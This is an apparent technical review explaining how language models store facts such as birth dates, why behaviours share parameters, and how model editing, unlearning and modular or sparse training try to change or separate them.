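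Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations each. When the embeddings were trainable, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise everything, but when they were random and frozen, 16 relations required 512 dimensions because the facts had to go into the other weights. The researchers then froze a trained model, invented new facts, and rewrote only the subjects' embeddings to encode them. The unchanged MLP still produced many of the correct new answers, so it had learned to select facts rather than store them. An experimenter who ablated that MLP would lose all the answers and might easily conclude that it had stored the facts.

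The geometric solution entangles facts about the same subject because they share a vector. When the embeddings had too few dimensions, 78–84% of the errors were answers that belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, as if a model gave Einstein's year of death for his year of birth. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%.

### Why memorised text may reuse general features

The explanations so far are that training permits sharing, or that limited space makes it efficient. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that training favours sharing, at least when a model memorises text it sees repeatedly.

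Their proof concerns a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, so its weights multiply out to a single matrix W. The network trains on many texts that appear once and on one text that appears many times. Each text's input vector has a part in a general subspace, which carries meaning, and a part in a memorisation subspace. In the memorisation subspace, the repeated text's part is perpendicular to every other text's, so it can act as a private label. Let W* be the smallest matrix that fits the other texts, using only the general subspace. Let Δ be the change in output needed to memorise the repeated text, and v its private label, with length 1. One solution is then:

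W_dis = W* + Δvᵀ

This solution is disentangled because subtracting Δvᵀ erases the repeated text without changing the output for any other text. An entangled solution makes part of the change through the general directions that the other texts use.

The proof compares the solutions by size, meaning the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. Because of the squaring, one large entry adds more to this sum than several small entries with the same total. In an invented example, memorising a text requires a change of 2, and the text activates its private label and three general directions with strength 1 each. Using the label alone takes a weight of 2, which adds 4 to the sum of squares. Using all four directions takes a weight of 0.5 on each, which adds 4 × 0.25 = 1. An earlier theorem about networks of this kind shows that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small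 steps, ends at the smallest matrix that fits the data. The entangled solution is smaller than W_dis, so gradient flow does not end at W_dis.

The theorem rules out the disentangled solution but doesn't identify the one that training reaches. It also assumes a squared-error loss, a special starting point for the weights, small weights in W*, and a change Δ that is larger than 1 and perpendicular to the outputs W* produces. The most important assumption is that an entangled solution exists which still fits every text. My example of the four directions also needs this assumption, because changing the general directions changes the output for other texts, and something has to offset that. If the other texts already fixed the output for every general direction, no offset would be possible and training would have to use the private label.

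In an experiment accompanying the proof, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 344 million parameters on about 16 million tokens of simple children's stories. Training used 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then used two methods to look for the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched off the neurons each method identified. One method learned which neurons to prune, and the other, integrated gradients, scored each neuron's contribution.

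With both methods, removing the purely natural stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the version with random strings did. Integrated gradients worked very well for removing the version with random strings but poorly for the natural text. The losses on repeated and new stories also fell together during training, with no separate memorisation phase.

This fits the theory, because an ordinary story activates many general features and a random string probably activates few. But a random string is also a distinctive trigger, which may simply make the responsible neurons easier to find, so the failure on natural text could be partly due to the search methods. Both methods remove whole neurons, and removing smaller components might have separated the behaviours better. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that entanglement is inherent to current training methods, and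 they propose a training method, MemSinks, to avoid it. Their suggestion goes further than either the proof or the experiment. Their evidence also concerns text learned word for word. Knowing a date of birth however the question is phrased is a different behaviour, which neither result covers.

### How recall develops during training

The order in which a model learns is another reason its behaviours share parts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model, trained on many more subjects than relations, goes through a stage where it has learned the relations but still ignores the subjects. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a random capital. This is probably because each relation appears with every subject, so the model gets far more practice on each relation than on each subject. The model therefore develops the parts that all answers of one kind share before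 it learns any single answer.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed a similar sequence in an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with six attributes per person, including date of birth. The model quickly learned which dates, cities and employers are common. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the level a model could reach without knowing anything about individuals, before it began to learn facts about particular people. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

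Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to how slowly the attention route from the name to the answer forms. Until the last position attends to the name, errors in the predicted date do not reach the name's position, where the MLPs would have to learn the fact. To test this, they saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training and trained new models with those patterns imposed. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than untrained ones, probably because they concentrated attention on the kind of attribute instead of the name.

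The model can also use this route for people it learns about later. It learned more in total when it was trained on a subset of people first and then on everyone, which makes sense if a route built for some people works for the rest. Everyone's date of birth would then depend on the same attention heads.

The facts were entangled too. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small MLP without attention reproduced the main effects on a toy task. The damage therefore seems to occur mostly in the MLPs, where learning one person's facts overwrites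 another's even though the two people have nothing in common.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed a full-size model, OLMo-7B, over 40 snapshots from early training, plus the finished model. For each of 160 facts, none involving dates as answers, they traced which heads and MLPs contributed to each token. They classed a head as general if it contributed, on average, to more than 10% of tokens in the test sentences, and used a 90% threshold for MLPs. Other heads and MLPs contributed mainly to names and answers, to the answers for one relation, or to the answer for one fact.

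| Heads in OLMo-7B (1,024 in total) | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one relation's answers | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one fact's answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

Hakimi and colleagues' summary, that general parts later specialise, describes only part of this change. General heads fell from 83% of the active heads to 55%, but their number more than doubled. Many specialised heads came from inactive ones, and specialised heads tended to return to general roles. The number of specialised heads grew only because new ones appeared faster than old ones stopped being specialised.

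The heads specific to one fact were the least stable. The sets found in the last snapshot and in the finished model had an overlap of only 0.2, where 1 means identical. This suggests that facts have no permanent heads in an ordinary model, but it does not show how fast such heads change, because the finished model had trained on more than three times as many tokens as the snapshot. The MLPs mostly stayed general throughout, though Hakimi and colleagues point out that an MLP block contains so many neurons that it will tend to look general whatever those neurons do.

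*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) derives a comparable order from theory. In its model of attention training, the heads start unspecialised and then align one after another with different signals in the data. Sharing is therefore not the only possible outcome of ordinary training.

### From toy models to language models

The gradients are equal in any layer that adds up its heads' outputs, so this result needs no extrapolation. Models also appear to spread computation across heads, as this equality allows. Braun and colleagues found that most of the query and key pieces of their small language model had some weight in every head, and that none belonged to a single head. They call this weak evidence of shared computation, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything important there.

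*Beyond Components* (2025) reports the converse case, in which one head performs several separate computations. The head detects the first token of a sequence along one direction, and picks out important entities and distinguishes meanings along two others. As in the toy models, the computations have separate directions, but removing the head removes all of them.

The capacity results are less certain to apply to real language models. The theories of Nichani and colleagues and of Ravfogel and colleagues describe one-layer models that memorise random facts, whereas real facts have patterns that a model can exploit, such as the link between a person's nationality and birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of their geometric solution in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Linear maps could often read out a person's attributes at the last token of the name, most accurately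 between about 50% and 80% of the way through the layers. The input embeddings contained a weaker form of this signal, so the early MLPs in a deep model may assemble the stack of facts that the toy model keeps in its embedding. These tests are correlational, so they do not show that later layers select from the stack as the toy MLP does.

The minimum-norm argument assumes the conditions least like those of real language models. Language models are nonlinear, they use different training algorithms and starting weights, and their training normally stops long before they fit their data perfectly. Gradient flow's tendency to find small-norm solutions may persist despite some of these differences, but nobody has shown that it makes a transformer store dates of birth in its general features.

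None of the theories predicts where a particular model will store a particular fact. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether probing a larger model can show if a specific fact is in its attention matrices or its MLPs.

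## What goes wrong when a spread-out fact is edited or erased?

Suppose an engineer wants a trained model to give a different year for Einstein's birth, or to stop giving one. Retraining the model from scratch on corrected text would cost too much, so most methods change a small set of its weights. This can miss some of the routes by which the model retrieves the fact, harm other behaviours that depend on the same weights, or stop the answer from appearing while the information stays in the model.

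### Writing a new fact into one MLP

After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix W of one middle-layer MLP as an associative memory that maps a key vector k to a value vector Wk. The key is the MLP's neuron activity at the last token of a person's name, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

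To move Einstein's birth year to 1889, ROME first runs his name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activity, which gives his key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model complete "Albert Einstein was born in the year" with 1889. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Albert Einstein is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats him as a physicist. Finally, it changes the matrix so that k\* returns v\*:

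new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia, so it records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. The added matrix has rank one, which means it can only add more or less of a single vector, v\* − Wk\*. It adds the whole of that vector for Einstein's key. For another person's key k, it adds this fraction:

leak = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

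In an invented example, each key has two numbers. The first stands for a direction that all physicists share, and the second for a rare direction. C gives the shared direction a weight of 100 and the rare one a weight of 1. Einstein's key is (1, 1) and Niels Bohr's is (1, 0). The leak to Bohr is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Without C in the formula, it would be 50%. But if Bohr's key were (1, 0.5), the leak would be about 50% even with C, because the two men would also share the rare direction.

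Other facts about Einstein have no such protection. A token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the key at his name is the same whatever question follows it, and the edit adds the same vector each time. Whether this also changes his year of death depends on v\*, and the penalty covers only one kind of prompt. Heinzerling and Inui found that pushing a person's birth year along one direction usually moved the year of death as well.

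On a test set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer after 99.8% of ROME's edits.

### Spreading the change and protecting other facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods pursue the same objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error in it, and this makes it possible to solve for many facts in one step:

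change in W = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the values the matrix should return and those it returns now. C₀ serves the same purpose as C but includes a constant factor that sets the weight of the old associations.

MEMIT also divides the change among several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, the band in which tracing found that MLPs matter most. The method works out how the residual stream at the end of the name should look after layer 8, then goes through the layers in order and gives each one an equal share of what is still missing:

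share of layer l = (missing change) / (8 − l + 1)

MEMIT therefore tries to make a sixth of the change at layer 3, a fifth of the remainder at layer 4, and so on until layer 8, where it tries to make all of the change that is left. It measures the remaining change again after editing each layer, because each edit alters the next layer's input.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answers 96.7% of the time, or 89.7% when the question was paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before. After ROME made the same 10,000 edits one after another, the model gave the new answers 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

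AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, makes the protection of other facts a strict condition. With the keys of the protected facts as the columns of K₀, the change Δ has to satisfy:

Δ K₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

AlphaEdit does this by projecting the change onto input directions that the protected keys don't use. In the example with two numbers per key, protecting Bohr at (1, 0) leaves the rare direction free, and an edit along it still changes the output for Einstein. If AlphaEdit must also protect a third physicist with the key (1, 0.5), the protected keys use both directions and no safe edit remains. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, and AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if the protected keys hardly use it, so there is usually room for an edit. But the protection is approximate, and it depends on how well the sampled keys represent everything else the model knows.

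Small side effects can accumulate over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time, inserting up to 2,000 facts with MEMIT. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model's answers about similar subjects got steadily worse. The model also lost some of the facts inserted earlier, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

### What one new birth year should change

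If Einstein had been born in 1889, several other answers would have to change as well.

| Question | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| In which year was Einstein born? | 1879 | 1889 |
| How old was Einstein when he died in 1955? | 76 | 66 |
| Who was older, Einstein or Niels Bohr? | Einstein | Bohr |
| When was the physicist who proposed general relativity born? | 1879 | 1889 |
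| In which year did Einstein die? | 1955 | 1955 |
| In which year was Bohr born? | 1885 | 1885 |

The usual tests of editing cover only part of this list. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* checks whether an edit carries over to paraphrases, whether it leaves facts about similar people unchanged, and whether the model still writes fluent text. These checks cover Einstein's birth year and Bohr's, but none of the answers that follow from Einstein's new birth year.

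If the model works out Einstein's age at death by subtracting his year of birth from his year of death, its answer may change after the edit, but if it has memorised "died at 76" as a separate fact, it will still answer 76. The comparison with Bohr also depends on whether the model works out the answer or has memorised it. The question about general relativity doesn't contain Einstein's name, so the model never produces his key at a name token, and the edit may have no effect. For the same reason, the edit should have little effect on a question that gives the date and asks for the person.

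### The layer that tracing marks is not the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer from tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where each fact is stored, choosing the layer separately for each fact should work better still. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The researchers traced each fact and then edited it with ROME at nine different layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

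rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 in which ROME and MEMIT edits are known to work. But where tracing placed a fact hardly affected how well edits to it worked. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

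Part of the explanation may be that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Edits at the last layer probably fail because no attention heads come after it to carry the change from the name to the end of the prompt. But the high scores can't fully explain the result, because it also held when the researchers scored edits by paraphrases or by side effects on similar subjects.

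This held for other kinds of edit too, including one meant to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across five kinds of edit and four methods (ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move), tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The link was closest when the edit used the same noisy version of the name that tracing uses, but that kind of edit has little practical value.

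The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. This fits the way later heads read the residual stream. They read the total, so one large enough addition can override what five or ten other layers contribute. But the researchers noted that earlier work had found that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers usually did little harm, which weakens the objection for those layers.

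They also propose that tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while editing depends on where a change to the weights has the most effect. If so, the tracing results can be right and still be a poor guide to the best layer to edit. Tracing did help with choosing a token, since it pointed to the last token of the name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

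Another explanation is that tracing, like any denoising test, can't distinguish a layer that retrieved the fact from one that only passed it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues avoided this problem in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) by swapping weights instead of activity. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. They then ran the original model on a prompt, using the fine-tuned weights only at selected token positions. If the model produced the new fact, the fine-tuned weights at those positions were enough to produce it.

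They found that the fine-tuned weights supply the new fact by two routes. In one, the weights add the fact to the stream at the first actor's name, much as in the earlier account of recall. In the other, the weights retrieve the fact only at the last token of the prompt, even though the stream at the name contains nothing about the new film. Using the fine-tuned weights at both places recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. For some models and sentences, either route alone was enough.

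The route at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. It relied mainly on the attention output matrices, the late MLPs, and attention that had learned the form of the task. ROME and MEMIT edit earlier MLPs at the name, so they might leave this route intact in the newer models, though Nief and colleagues did not test that. They studied facts a model learned in fine-tuning, and facts from its original training may behave differently. When they used Wikipedia articles about recent films instead of invented facts, each route alone was weaker, but the two together still recovered most of the performance.

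*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) draws on both studies to distinguish causal involvement from editable storage. A layer can help produce an answer without containing the weights an engineer should change.

### Maps that go out of date

Localisation describes a model's weights at one moment, and further training changes them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, looked at what this means for methods that first find the parts a task depends on and then train only those parts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B without any such restriction on tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment and Boolean logic. As training went on, they repeatedly traced each task's circuit, treating every weight matrix as a part, and measured how far it had moved:

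circuit distance = Σ |effect of a connection now − its effect at the start|

Fine-tuning changed the circuits substantially, even for tasks the model already did well. The model scored above 85% on a gender task before fine-tuning, which still replaced many of the important parts of that circuit. Freezing everything outside the original circuit would have frozen some of the parts that training would otherwise have used.

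Attention matrices moved much more than MLP matrices. Chen and colleagues conclude that training only the located parts has looked successful largely because researchers test it on editing and unlearning, which involve factual knowledge and so depend mostly on MLPs. This is fairly reassuring for birth dates, because it suggests that a map of the relevant MLPs stays valid longer than a map of the relevant heads.

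The facts in those MLPs may still be unstable. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on facts about new people, its attention patterns hardly changed, but its MLPs apparently lost facts about earlier people. The two results are compatible because circuit distance measures how much each matrix matters to a task, and a matrix can matter just as much after its contents change.

### Erasing a fact instead of replacing it

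To change a fact in a model, such as a person's birth year, an engineer needs to make the new answer outweigh the old one. Erasing the fact is harder, because the engineer has to remove every source of the old answer.

The simplest approach is to delete parts of the model. Early pruning experiments on Meta's OPT and Galactica models compared how active each neuron was on computer code and on general text, and deleted the neurons that were more active on code. Deletion proceeded in rounds, because other parts could take over after each one. The models lost their ability to predict code faster than their ability to predict general text, especially the larger models. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked much less well, and the separation was poorer in attention layers than in MLPs. These experiments targeted broad abilities, but Ghosal and colleagues later had the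 same trouble separating closely related behaviours when they tried to prune memorised stories out of a model.

More recent methods keep the neurons and change their weights. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, adapt editing so that the name leads to a neutral output, such as the token that ends a text. They also require the new output to be perpendicular to the old one. With the old values of the facts to be forgotten as the columns of M, and V for a set of perpendicular directions that spans them, the method replaces W with:

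new W = P · D · W, where P = I − VVᵀ

D is a matrix chosen to map the forgotten keys to the neutral output and leave a sample of other keys unchanged. P then removes any component along the old values, so Mᵀ times the new output is zero.

AlphaEdit restricts the directions an edit can read from, whereas ZeroUnlearn restricts the directions the layer can write to. ZeroUnlearn's restriction can also affect other facts, because P acts on the output for every input. If Bohr's value overlaps with Einstein's, the layer can no longer write the overlapping part for Bohr either, whatever D is. The effect is small when there are few facts to forget, because n facts remove at most n of the stream's thousands of dimensions. This is one reason Lin and colleagues recommend the formula for small sets and use a training-based version for larger ones. The restriction applies only to the layers they edit,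 so other layers can still write in the old directions.

All these methods must choose which layers to change, and most use the same ones for every fact. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that no single layer suits every fact. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B using TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The target was trained on every author, but the oracle was not trained on the authors that the target would later have to forget. They then ran the oracle on questions about those authors, replacing its residual stream at the last token with the target's from the same layer.

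The oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens without help, probably because many are common words or follow from the words before. It predicted all of them when given the target's stream. A replacement near the last layer is almost bound to succeed, since by then the stream contains the finished prediction. The earliest layer from which every later replacement works is more informative, and it varied widely between answers. After that layer, even a model that has never learned the fact can turn the stream into the right answer.

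TULIP estimates this layer for each answer token by converting the stream directly into vocabulary scores and finding the layer from which the right token stays ranked first. It then trains the model to make the stream at that layer perpendicular to the token's vector in the final matrix. The training signal reaches only that layer and the ones below it. An additional term keeps the stream unchanged on other questions, because layers that build the answer to one question may only pass along the answer to another.

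Kim and colleagues compared the resulting models with the oracle using a statistical test that gives values near 1 when two models respond alike and near 0 when they clearly differ. When the target had to forget a tenth of the authors, TULIP scored 0.72 and the best of five other methods scored 0.16. On the same task with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, however, TULIP scored 0.16 and another method scored 0.37. A high score means that the test found no clear difference between the models' answers, which doesn't show that the information is gone.

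TULIP's success with separate layers need not conflict with the finding in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that it was best to edit the same early-to-middle layer whatever tracing showed. The two studies looked at different positions and tasks. ROME writes a new answer at the name, where one strong addition is enough. TULIP removes an existing answer at the last token, where it has to act at or before the point where that answer is complete.

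### A case where localisation helped

Ko and colleagues used localisation to erase knowledge of people from models that take both pictures and text. They wanted to do this without examples of what the model should retain, because such data may be unavailable or private by the time someone asks for deletion. Training only on what the model should forget tends to ruin its other abilities, so choosing which weights to change matters more than usual.

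Researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a set of personal profiles and ran three tests on it. Causal tracing found that MLPs in layers 0 to 5 mattered most when the question gave the person's name, and those in layers 7 to 12 when it came with a photograph. The researchers then copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, which had never learned the profiles. Copying only the MLPs restored about 80% of what copying both MLPs and attention restored, and copying only attention restored 58%, so the two contributions overlap. The MLPs in layers 8 to 15 added the most, which is close to the range that causal tracing found for photographs.

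The third test checked whether changes there would harm vision. It measured how strongly each weight affected answers about who a person is, such as where they live, and answers about what the picture shows, such as hair colour. The two patterns overlapped least in the language model's MLPs, more in its attention, and most in the parts that process images.

The method, PAVA, therefore trains only the selected MLP layers. It makes the model less likely to state the personal facts and trains it to keep its earlier answers about clothes, hair and background in the same photographs.

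| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct on people to forget (%) | Correct on people to retain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| PAVA | 36.0 | 74.9 |
| NPO, the same forgetting loss without the other two steps | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| MANU, which prunes neurons and uses retain data | 46.0 | 45.7 |

PAVA made the model forget more than NPO did and retain about as much, though the model still gave more than a third of the facts it was meant to forget. Ko and colleagues say that restricting which layers were changed reduced the side effects, and that the questions about appearance preserved the model's vision, so localisation accounts for only part of the result.

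This result is consistent with tracing's failure to guide ROME's edits. Ko and colleagues chose one set of layers for everyone, rather than using tracing to choose a different layer for each fact. They used other tests to confirm that those layers stored the information, and judged the choice largely by what else it damaged. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of profiles may also store them more compactly than ordinary training stores facts about famous people.

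In their tracing, a photograph and a name lead to the same facts through MLPs in different layers, so training that removes the route from the photograph may leave the route from the name.

### Telling the three failures apart

A single score can't distinguish the three failures, because each needs a different test.

| Failure | Test | Sign of failure in the Einstein example |
|---|---|---|
| The change misses a route to the fact | Reach the fact through paraphrases, descriptions, pictures and consequences | The model gives 1889 as the year of birth but 76 as the age at death |
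| The change harms behaviours that share the parts | Ask about similar people, other facts about the same person and unrelated subjects | Bohr's birth year or Einstein's year of death moves |
| The change hides the fact without removing it | Inspect or disturb the model's internal state, or retrain it briefly | The model no longer gives 1879, but the year returns after a small change to the weights |

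If an edit or erasure misses one of the routes through which a model recalls a fact, the old fact still appears in ordinary use when someone asks a question that uses that route. A test can therefore detect only the routes its questions use, and paraphrases of one sentence will miss most of them. Testing each layer or position separately can also mislead, because the fact may survive through one route when another is disabled.

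Damage to a model's other abilities can look like successful erasure, because a model that produces nonsense also stops giving people's dates of birth. Ko and colleagues tell them apart by scoring whether answers are correct and whether they are relevant. After a good erasure, the model answers "Where does this person live?" with a place, but the wrong one. If it no longer names a place, the training has damaged its ability to answer. In Qwen2.5-VL, PAVA kept relevance at 98% while correctness fell to 36%. Researchers should also test for harm after the whole series of edits, since one edit may cause too little damage to notice.

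Hidden knowledge is the hardest to detect because ordinary questions don't bring it out. Lowering the probability of "1879" can train the late layers to suppress an answer that earlier layers still produce. Kim and colleagues report that TULIP remained effective when they rounded the model's weights to fewer digits. This is a useful check because rounding can undo small changes that only mask an answer. Their replacement experiment could also show that the fact is still there, if the stream from a supposedly cleaned model makes the oracle output 1879. Another test is to retrain the model briefly and see whether it recovers the fact faster than a model without it could learn it. In all these tests, recovering the fact proves that it remained, but failing to recover it may only mean that the test checked the wrong place.

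## Can sparse or modular training separate behaviours without labels?

Editing and erasure start from a trained model, in which behaviours already share parts. Several research groups have instead changed the training or the architecture to make the parts more separate. The methods in this section use no labels to specify, for example, which examples concern dates of birth or where the model should store them. Some penalise connections, some hold most weights at zero, and some send each token through only part of the network. On small networks, these methods often produce smaller, more readable circuits, but none ensures that a particular behaviour gets its own part of the network.

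### Charging for long connections

The neurons in a layer of an ordinary network have no positions. Swapping two of them, along with all their connections, leaves the loss unchanged, so training has no reason to keep neurons that work together close to each other. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that brains are different, because a long nerve fibre costs energy and space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position and charges for the length of each connection:

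loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (length of connection) · |weight|

The neurons of each layer lie along a line, and the layers are stacked. The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus the gap between the layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the sideways distances, this would be the standard L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

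A hypothetical network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with one of each on the left and one on the right. Each output has to copy the input on its own side. The two sides are 2 units apart and the layers are 0.5 units apart, so a straight connection has length 0.5 and a diagonal one has length 2.5. If the neurons only add up their inputs, at least three wirings copy the inputs perfectly. In the mixed wiring, one hidden neuron carries the sum of the two inputs, the other carries their difference, and the outputs combine these to recover the original inputs.

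| Wiring | Weights | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Cost with lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input uses the hidden neuron on its own side | 4 of size 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Each input uses the hidden neuron on the other side | 4 of size 1 | 4 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Both inputs use both hidden neurons | 8 of size 0.71 | 4 | 5.7 | 8.5 |

A penalty on squared weights is the same for all three wirings. A penalty on absolute weights is lower for the two that keep the inputs apart. When the penalty also takes the length of each connection into account, it is by far the lowest for the straight wiring, but it is higher for the crossed wiring than for the mixed one, although the crossed wiring separates the inputs just as well. Gradient descent can get stuck in arrangements like the crossed one, so Liu and colleagues pause training every 200 steps and swap neurons within a layer wherever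 this lowers the penalty. Swapping the two hidden neurons turns the crossed wiring into the straight one without changing the output.

In one test, a small network had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, (x₁ + x₃)³ and x₂² + sin(πx₄). It split into two parallel modules. In another, the three formulas x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² overlapped, and the network computed each square once and reused it. Removing the neuron for x₁² should then damage all three outputs. The penalty encourages this sharing, since a second copy would need more connections. A model has to recognise a person to give either their date or place of birth, so this kind of training would probably leave that step shared.

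Modules that look separate in a diagram may also be unable to work alone. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, where sums start again from zero after 58. The network formed three parallel modules, and removing one lowered accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but the remaining two should have been enough if each were reliable alone. The arrangement was also hard to predict, since random changes to the starting weights with a standard deviation of only one millionth led to noticeably different connections in the later layers.

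The loss in performance was modest on most tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. Error on two of the formula tasks rose about 8-fold and 11-fold, but remained small. The small scale of the experiments is a bigger limitation. Every experiment ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and the only transformer had two layers with one head each. In a transformer, all layers read and write the same residual stream, so reordering its dimensions for one layer reorders them for every other. *Growing Brains* (2023) extended the method to recurrent networks, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, but neither shows how this kind of training would affect the facts in a language model.

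### Charging for connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, dispense with positions. They divide a layer's inputs and outputs into clusters before training and measure how much of the weight matrix stays inside them:

clusterability C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

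loss = prediction error − λ · C

If C equals 1, the clusters don't interact within that matrix. With k clusters of equal size, random weights give a C of about 1/k. Ordinary training raises C only slightly. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a search for two natural clusters reached about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had earlier found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than random ones. Some structure therefore emerges without help, but much less than one would need to study the clusters in isolation. Golechha and colleagues used arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons because natural clusters brought no lasting benefit as a starting point.

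They trained an image network with four such clusters. They switched off each cluster to test whether a class needed it, then switched off the other three to test whether that cluster was enough on its own. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. The cluster for ships also helped recognise aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts.

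Circuit size is the number of parameters left after removing connections that contributed nothing to a class. Circuits trained without the penalty had on average 61.25% more parameters than those trained with it. The clustered network, trained with the penalty, still recognised every class with more than 95% accuracy.

The results for language models are weaker. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with the penalty on its MLP matrices. Most predictions then needed only one or two of the four clusters, whereas many needed three or four in a model fine-tuned without the penalty. This does not show that all predictions about one subject need the same cluster, which an engineer would want to know before deleting one. They report no overall loss of performance in the models they studied, but they did not examine how the trade-off changes with harder tasks and larger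 models. Their language-model experiments also did not cluster the attention heads, which help carry a recalled fact from the name to the answer.

### Holding most weights at zero

A stricter approach limits how many connections, or nonzero weights, the model can have. In the earlier example of memorising a text, a preference for small squared weights favoured four weights of 0.5 over a single weight of 2. A limit on the number of connections favours the single weight, because it uses one connection instead of four.

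In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied such a limit while training small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Each neuron therefore reads from and writes to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many dimensions.

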